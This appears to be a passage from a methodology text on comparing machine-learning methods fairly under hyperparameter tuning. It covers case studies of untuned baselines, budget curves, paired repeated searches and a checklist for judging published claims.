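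When all eight models were tuned on the test set, only 2 of the 40 ranks changed. In both cases, a model overtook one whose validation-tuned accuracy was within 0.3 points of its own, a gap much smaller than the variation from run to run. The top model did not change on any benchmark. Randomly redrawing the 30 repetitions, with every model tuned on the validation set, changed about 2.7 of the 40 ranks on average, so the two changes are no more than would be expected by chance.

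Like the earlier findings on reused test sets, this result suggests that the bias largely cancels when everyone does the same amount of selecting. It doesn't cover the 250-against-5 case, because every model had 30 trials. Fregonara and colleagues didn't test Bayesian optimisation, but they note that methods which reuse earlier results, including Bayesian optimisation and manual tuning, could produce larger gaps.

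### How much tuning alone can gain

*Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) shows how large the effect of unequal tuning effort can be. Snoek and his colleagues started with a three-layer image network that the expert Alex Krizhevsky had tuned by hand in 2009. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 18%, which matched the best published result obtained without enlarging the training data. They kept the network's design and tuned nine hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the number of epochs and four weight penalties, on a withheld validation set. The best configuration had a test error of 14.98%.

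Score inflation can't explain that gap, because the 14.98% was measured on test images, and with 10,000 of them the standard error is about 0.4 points. The search chose a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the expert's and a much weaker penalty on the second layer than on the first. The result shows that tuning alone, with the same architecture, lowered the error by three points. It doesn't show that the software beats a person on equal terms, because Snoek and colleagues don't report how many trials the expert ran. If someone had published a new architecture with that much tuning and compared it with the 18%, it would have seemed like a large advance.

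Two other comparisons in the same work used the lowest validation loss that each search found. On a model of topics in Wikipedia articles, Bayesian optimisation beat an earlier grid search of 288 configurations in a fraction of the runs. These results show that the search is efficient, but a lower validation loss may also reflect more luck.

Five years later, the same kind of search reversed a ranking of architectures. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, had become a standard baseline for language modelling, and newer designs had beaten it. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned it alongside two of them, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave all three the same parameter limits and tuned six or seven hyperparameters with Google Vizier,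 a service that uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

The table gives test results on the Penn Treebank, a standard body of English text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 60 words every time would score 60.

| Network | Earlier published perplexity | After tuning, 24 million parameters | Improvement |
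|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Tuning doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the earlier results come from different code and from networks of 24 to 28 million parameters. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their setup favours LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had tuned it more thoroughly. They call this "nearly unavoidable during model development", because developers keep adjusting a model until it works.

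Earlier papers had used settings tuned on the Penn Treebank for a second dataset, Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, its test perplexity was 76.3. When they tuned it on Wikitext-2 itself, its perplexity fell to 65.9.

With so many trials, the tuner could also have overfitted the validation set. Melis and colleagues retrained the winning configurations from new random seeds, and the original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If all 1,500 configurations had been equally good, the gap would have been more than three standard deviations, so the tuner had mostly found real differences. Retraining doesn't detect configurations that happen to suit the validation split, so they also checked the gap between validation and test scores, which was very stable across models. They concluded that a perplexity difference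 of 1.0 is reliable. By that standard, the LSTM's lead over NAS is real on both datasets (1.4 and 3.9). On a third, Enwik8, the differences were tiny.

Other researchers reached a similar result at the same time. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) describes a plain LSTM that beat the state of the art on both word-level datasets, with almost the same settings for each. Melis and colleagues' tuned LSTM soon became a reference result, for example in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017). But few researchers had the compute to repeat their procedure. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) chose settings from only 60 random candidates because its models took so long to train. Those models trained for 200 epochs, whereas the baseline had trained for 29.

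### Baselines that nobody retuned

In recommender systems, the neglected baselines were much simpler. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a neural network for producing a short list of recommendations. They asked the original researchers for any missing code or data and could reproduce seven.

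They then tuned several simple methods, most of which recommend items similar to those a user already liked, or items that similar users liked. Each had only a few hyperparameters and got 35 trials of Bayesian search, the first five random. With one exception, the neural networks kept the settings their inventors had published for the same datasets. The next table gives one result for each network. Hit rate is the share of users whose held-out item appears in the recommended list, precision is the share of the list that is relevant, and recall is the share of a user's relevant items that the list contains.

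| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural network | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate in top 5 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.054 | 0.214 |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 5 | 0.549 | 0.492 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 |
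| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.263 | 0.220 |

Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural recommenders. NeuMF beat the simple methods on MovieLens but lost to two of them on another dataset, and a tuned linear model called SLIM beat it on MovieLens, scoring 0.559. Mult-VAE beat every simple method but had no consistent lead over SLIM. CVAE and CDL did better on some datasets when the recommendation list had 100 items or more.

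Both distortions contributed to the original claims. The CMN paper gave no information on how its baselines were tuned, and the MCRec paper took the settings of two baselines from an earlier publication instead of tuning them for its own datasets. The code for MCRec and NeuMF chose the number of training epochs on the test set, so only the new method's score benefited from chance variation in that set. SpectralCF had a different problem, because the data split released with its code was clearly not random. Its recall was 50% above the best simple method on that split, but on random splits it did slightly worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

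One objection is that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reversed the imbalance, since they ran a new search for the simple methods but not for most of the networks, which they planned to retune later. The objection has some merit for close results such as CMN's, but less for CDL, which the best simple method beat by a factor of four. The networks' inventors also had good reason to pick strong settings for their own methods, and had chosen them for these same datasets.

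Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress". Several later papers had used NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline, but beating NeuMF doesn't show an improvement over the stronger methods that NeuMF never beat. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem in a larger sample, where simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural approaches that the team managed to reproduce.

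A similar review of metric learning followed in 2020. Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same kind close together, so that, for example, searching with a picture of one bird species returns other pictures of that species. The main design choice is the loss function that training minimises. Papers proposing new losses often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006.

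In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low numbers for the old losses to a 2016 paper. Its code used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set the triplet margin hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the numbers. Some also compared a new loss on a stronger network with old losses on a weaker one. Before any metric learning, one of the common networks already found the right bird species for 51% of images, and another did so for 41%.

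Most of the papers also had no validation set. Researchers checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the best value, so the new methods' scores were partly due to luck. These scores were then compared with weak baselines that had been copied.

Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods using the same network on three datasets. For each method, they ran 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation with four-fold cross-validation on half of the classes, trained ten models with the best hyperparameters, and tested them on the other half. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

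| Loss | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On the bird dataset, the 2006 contrastive loss had the highest accuracy of all 14 methods. On the other two datasets, the best newer loss beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points, well outside the confidence intervals of about half a point or less. Thirteen years of new losses had therefore brought some real progress, but far less than a doubling of accuracy.

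Giving every method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a setting left out of the search can favour one method as much as extra trials can. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 for all methods, and when they raised it to 256 on the bird dataset, FastAP caught up with the others.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this case to teach the harm of faulty evaluation. It contrasts the steady rise in published accuracy with the nearly flat trend that Musgrave and colleagues found.

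### Budgets and starting points in recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks for tabular data report the tuning budget as part of the result. *TabArena* (2025), whose benchmark was used in two experiments described earlier, scores each model with default settings, after tuning, and as a weighted ensemble of the tuned configurations. Its maintainers update it continuously, which should make it harder for a badly run baseline to remain in use for years, as the 2016 metric-learning numbers did.

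Whether neural networks beat boosted trees on tabular data depends on the computing budget. Boosted trees were still strong, but neural networks had caught up when they had more time and could combine several configurations. Pretrained foundation models did best on small datasets. A paper that gave only one of these families a long search could have reported a different winner.

Some newer methods make it harder to distinguish a default model from a tuned one. *TabPack* (2026) presents a method that builds an ensemble from many hyperparameter configurations. On TabArena it beat everything except foundation models in the default category, although its defaults already include a choice among many configurations. Its developers warn that TabArena's small validation sets may be a problem for it. They also selected the ensemble members by training loss for this benchmark because they had seen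 that variant do better on the benchmark's classification tasks, and a count of trials would not include this additional selection.

Since 2023, researchers have also asked whether a large language model can tune hyperparameters better than classical software. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the training of a small language model. Each method had the same starting configuration, 24 hours of GPU time and three seeds. The score was validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

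With a fixed list of 14 hyperparameters, TPE reached 0.9768, while every method that relied only on a language model stayed at 0.986 or above. An agent that could rewrite the training code did better than those methods, reaching 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is effectively tied with TPE, since the difference is about a tenth of the variation between seeds. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 adjusted some of a classical optimiser's proposals.

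These are validation scores, so they are somewhat optimistic. Each run had about 290 to 630 trials, but many crashed for lack of memory, leaving each method with roughly 245 to 300 usable scores. Luck should therefore contribute a similar amount to each method's best score.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, June 2026) examines the starting point. In earlier work, language models had seemed to find good configurations within a few trials. Rodrigues and colleagues ran one such system, with Claude Haiku as the adviser, on eight tabular datasets with five seeds each. All the methods searched the same space of four model types. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy after a given number of trials. The language model stopped after 12 trials.

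| Trials | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Language model | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |

The system's first trial was always the same fixed configuration, a random forest with 100 trees, which it scored before consulting the language model. The language model's apparent head start of two to five points therefore does not come from the model. Starting accuracy was the same to within 0.01 points across seven language models.

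Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same first configuration. The language model's lead shrank to 0.2 points after two trials and disappeared by five, and after 12 trials the language model was 0.37 points behind. Its own proposals raised the cross-validation score by 0.40 points over the default, but on test data the chosen models were no better than the default (a difference of −0.01 points). Without a test set, the 0.40 points would have looked like a small gain from tuning.

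One sensible configuration was as good as five to twelve random trials, so a hand-tuned baseline with five expert trials is stronger than the five random draws in the example above. When the person tuning the baseline knows the method well, the gap in search effort is smaller than the trial counts suggest.

On the test data, seven of the eight datasets showed no real difference between the language model, the default and classical search with 40 trials. The eighth, a vehicle-recognition task, accounted for nearly all of classical search's advantage. Random search reached 82.4% there, while the Haiku adviser stayed at 73.3%, close to the default, and giving it 40 trials didn't help. Two stronger advisers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, reached 82%, so the failure is specific to some models and may not apply to newer ones. Only the default's role in the early lead was the same for all seven.

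## Running a fair comparison

A comparison between a tuned network and a baseline is fair if both methods have had the same chance to find good settings and neither final score is inflated by luck in the search. Most of the work comes before the first trial, because a team that has seen scores can no longer choose the metric or search space neutrally.

### The protocol in order

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new network beats boosted trees on a classification task.

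1. Write down the question and the metric. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a tuning guide, divides hyperparameters into scientific ones, whose effect the experiment should measure, nuisance ones, which need separate tuning for each method, and fixed ones. Here the choice between network and trees is the scientific hyperparameter, and the learning rate is a nuisance one. A team that picks the metric after seeing results has made one more selection. The sign is a headline metric that changes from table to table.
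2. Fix the search spaces, and make them wide enough to contain good settings for both methods. Tuning more hyperparameters spreads the trials more thinly, while fixing one limits the conclusion to that value. If the best configuration lies near the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow.
3. Fix the number of trials and any stopping rule, so that nobody can stop as soon as the favoured method is ahead. Optuna's samplers start with ten random trials by default, so a smaller budget than that isn't Bayesian optimisation at all. Unexplained budgets, such as 137 trials for one method and 52 for the other, suggest that the team decided as it went along.
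4. Put each method's default configuration among its first trials, above all the baseline's. The search then can't return anything with a worse validation score than the default, however poor the search space is. A tuned baseline that scores well below its own default is the sign that this step is missing.
5. Tune both methods with the same optimiser, splits and budget, and give them the same training recipe where possible. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite a study on CIFAR-10 in which a better recipe raised test accuracy by 3 points, while choosing the best network design added less than 1. A baseline score copied from an earlier paper usually means that the recipes differ.
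6. Log every trial, including crashes, restarts and the manual ones that came before the official search. If someone tried eight network designs by hand on the validation data, the network has had eight extra trials. The sign is a paper that counts the automated trials but doesn't explain where the design came from.
7. Choose one configuration per method by validation score, then score both once on untouched data. A results table with test scores for six variants of the new method and one for the baseline shows that the authors skipped this step.

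### Equal trials or equal compute

Giving each method the same number of trials favours the slower one, because each of its trials uses more compute. If they get the same compute instead, the faster method has the advantage because it can try more configurations, and efficient code and suitable hardware also improve a method's results.

Training time per trial can differ greatly between models. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tuned a convolutional network and logistic regression to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment. One training run took 39 seconds on a graphics card for the network and 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Fifty trials would take about 33 minutes for the network and 78 seconds for logistic regression. Logistic regression could run 250 trials in the time the network needs for ten.

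Published benchmarks use very different budgets. *TabArena* lists 14 benchmarks for tabular data, including itself, with budgets ranging from one to 1,000 configurations per model. Only six set a time limit, ranging from 3 to 200 hours.

Time limits also have to be enforced. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines a comparison of automated machine-learning tools on 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds, and traces inflated results to unenforced limits and selection on the test set. It is safest to record how long each search actually took. Lindauer and Hutter add that if a method trains many candidates before picking one, that time also counts toward its budget.

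Giving each method the same number of trials suits a claim about the methods themselves, provided their search spaces are of similar size, while giving each the same compute suits advice to someone with a fixed amount of hardware. In either case, a team should report the quantity it did not equalise.

### Performance as a function of budget

The ranking of methods may reverse when the search budget changes. *Show Your Work* proposes plotting the expected best validation score after T trials, for every T up to the number run. This needs no extra training if the trials come from random search.

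Suppose the search ran B trials, and sort their scores from v₍₁₎, the lowest, to v₍B₎, the highest. If someone draws T of these trials at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that all of them come from the lowest i is (i/B)ᵀ. The chance that the best of them is exactly trial i is therefore the difference between two such terms, and the estimate is

V_T = Σ v₍ᵢ₎ [ (i/B)ᵀ − ((i−1)/B)ᵀ ]

In the sentiment experiment, logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to ten trials, and the network had the higher score with more trials. In another case, the best way to represent words changed with the compute available. Simple word vectors were best below two hours, a frozen pretrained language model between about six hours and a day, and a fine-tuned one at ten days.

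Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. They proposed drawing T different trials instead, which changes the weight on v₍ᵢ₎ to C(i−1, T−1)/C(B, T), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In one simulation with 25 trials per method, the original estimate ranked a simple network above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25, although the LSTM was truly better.

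The original team, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, responded with a comparison of the estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They found that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next, and at T = B it is just the best score observed. When they drew sets of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones for each of two text classifiers, the unbiased version gave the wrong winner more often than the original did. They recommend the original, though the choice matters little if the search runs many more trials than the largest budget on the plot. Bootstrap confidence intervals are a bigger problem. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 trials, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by T = 20.

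Neither version removes the luck in the validation scores. If all configurations in the running example have a true accuracy of 85%, the curve still climbs to 87.25% after 250 trials. The remedy is to keep the same weights but replace each validation score with the test score of the same trial. The curve then shows the expected test score of the configuration that validation would have chosen. For example, suppose five trials have these scores:

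| Trial, in order of validation score | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 81% |
| | 82% | 82% |
| | 83% | 84% |
| | 85% | 86% |
| Highest | 88% | 85% |

For T = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. The two curves start together and then separate:

| Budget T | Expected best validation accuracy | Expected test accuracy of the chosen trial |
|---|---|---|
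| 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 85.2% |

The team may plot this curve as long as it doesn't use it to pick a configuration or a budget.

The formula doesn't work for Bayesian optimisation, because each trial depends on the ones before it, so their order matters. Instead, the team has to run the search several times and average the incumbent's test score after each trial. Lindauer and Hutter recommend plotting this kind of average against compute.

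### Repeating the whole search

Running one search per method gives a single difference in test scores and doesn't show how much that difference would change on a rerun. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the sources of variation in five deep-learning tasks. The choice of data split caused the most variance. Changing a network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and rerunning a 200-trial search caused about as much as changing the weights. The common practice of averaging over seeds for the starting weights therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

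Their ideal procedure repeats everything: it draws a new split and new seeds, tunes both methods from scratch, scores both on the test part and starts again. Both methods get the same split each time, so an easy test set helps both. With k such pairs, the estimated probability that method A beats method B is

P(A > B) = (number of pairs in which A scores higher) / k

Fregonara and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Bouthillier and colleagues call A better if the 95% confidence interval for P(A > B) has a lower end above 0.5, so that noise alone is an unlikely explanation, and an upper end above 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated ordinary fluctuations from typical published improvements in their five tasks.

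The number of pairs follows from a standard formula for this kind of test. To keep both false alarms and missed differences at 5% when the true probability is 0.75, it requires

k ≥ ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × 0.25) )² ≈ 28.9

or 29 pairs. For a true probability of 0.6, the answer is 181.

### An example with 30 pairs

The team runs 30 pairs, with 50 trials per search. The network has the higher test accuracy in 23 pairs and the trees in seven, so P(A > B) is 23/30, or 0.77. A bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of the 30 pairs gives a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.90, which meets both conditions.

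| Wins for the network | P(A > B) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.83 | None, since noise could explain it |
| 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.87 | Network better |
| 23 of 30 | 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.90 | Network better |
| 195 of 300 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.70 | Real difference, but too small to matter |

With 30 pairs, the second condition never changes the result, because any interval that starts above 0.5 also extends past 0.75. A positive result therefore means that the network probably wins more often than not, but doesn't show that it wins three times out of four.

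The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the lead. Suppose the network averages 87.1% and the trees 86.5%, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With this lead of 0.6 points, the network would win about 23 of 30 pairs. If each method had run on its own splits, and its accuracy varied by 1.5 points between them, the same lead would have won only about 18, too few for the team to conclude that the network was better. A report should therefore give the average difference as well as the win rate.

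All 30 splits come from one dataset, so the interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment on these examples. Results on a newly collected dataset could differ by more. Bouthillier and colleagues discuss two approaches for claims about several datasets. Rank tests have little power with the usual three to five datasets. Requiring an improvement on every dataset, with a correction for multiple tests, works better with a few datasets but becomes very strict with many.

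The 30 pairs take 30 × 2 × 50 = 3,000 training runs. Tuning each method once and then retraining the two winning configurations on 30 new splits takes 160. In the study's calculation with 100 repetitions, this shortcut reduced the time from 1,070 hours to 21. In simulations with 50 repetitions, the win-rate test with the full procedure had about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of real improvements, and it still worked reasonably well with the shortcut. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false alarms and missed about 75% of real improvements.

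If the new splits cover the whole dataset, though, the lower-compute version has the same leak as cross-validating a winning configuration a second time, and this favours whichever method gained more from tuning. A team can avoid this by setting a test set aside at the start and redrawing only the training and validation sets, but its results then depend on that one test set.

### When part of the comparison is out of reach

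A well-known baseline may have years of tuning behind it. The team can retune it with the new method's budget and include its published settings as one of the trials, so that the baseline keeps the benefit of that work. If the new method still wins, that is strong evidence that it is better, but a loss is harder to interpret because the baseline has had more tuning. *Show Your Work* gives the general rule for unequal budgets: if the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning for it wouldn't change the result, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. For example, if a new language model tuned for 50 trials beats the LSTM with 1,500 trials described earlier, the win is evidence for the new model, but a loss could be due to its smaller budget.

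Budget curves can also give a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published score. For four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the expected number of random trials needed to match the reported accuracy ranged from 2 for a simple word-overlap model to 20 for the newly proposed one. With larger budgets, all four scored well above their published results. For BiDAF, a network that answers questions about a text, matching the original score took about 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics card. The original paper did not report how the model was tuned, so the score may have come from good intuition instead of many trials.

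If the team can't rerun the baseline, it has only a published score and can't make a paired comparison. On 2,000 test examples, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so an unpaired lead of less than about two points is weak evidence. The published score may also come from a model tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues suggest tuning the new method on the test set as well and disclosing this, since their rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. That seems acceptable as an extra column beside the score obtained without test-set tuning, but not as a replacement for it, because their evidence covers only random search with 30 trials.

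If a dataset is too small to set aside a test set, the team can repeat the paired searches inside nested cross-validation. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer bootstrap splits, where the team tunes and trains on a bootstrap sample of the data and tests on the examples left out of it. The team can then run any number of pairs without changing the size of the training data. A bootstrap sample can contain several copies of one example, and these must stay together when the team divides the sample into training and validation parts, as must several photographs of one skin lesion.

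### Comparing default settings

Some people object that most users never run 250 trials, so they care about how a method performs with its default settings. This is a reasonable concern, and comparing methods at their defaults addresses it with very little compute and no luck from a search. Default settings also often perform close to the best result available, as they did on seven of the eight datasets in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues.

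Comparing methods at their default hyperparameters is only fair if the developers didn't choose those defaults on the benchmark, since otherwise the defaults include tuning that isn't counted. This comparison also can't show which method is better after tuning. The clearest presentation includes both default and tuned results, with the defaults at the left-hand end of the budget curve.

### A checklist for reading someone else's paper

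Papers often leave out information that readers need. *Show Your Work* surveyed 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched. Conferences now ask for more. The AutoML conference's checklist, reproduced in *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025), includes questions on whether authors used the same protocol for every method, repeated their experiments and compared performance over time.

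The following questions are roughly in order of how much the answers can change a conclusion:

- Did the authors tune the baseline on this dataset? If they copied its settings or its score, the lead may come entirely from tuning.
- How many trials did each method get, including manual ones? If the new method had many more, the lead may not belong to the method.
- Which data chose the configuration, the stopping epoch and the final checkpoint? If the answer is the test set for one method only, ignore small leads.
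- Did both methods use the same training recipe, extra data and pretrained parts?
- Did the search include the baseline's default, and are the best values well inside their ranges?
- Is the lead larger than the standard error on the test set?
- How many times did the authors repeat the whole search, and did the data splits change or only the seeds?
- Would the ranking be the same with a tenth of the budget, or ten times as much? A budget curve answers the first half of this, and only more trials can answer the second.
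- Does the claim match the experiment? "Better after 50 trials on these three datasets" may be well supported when "better" is not.
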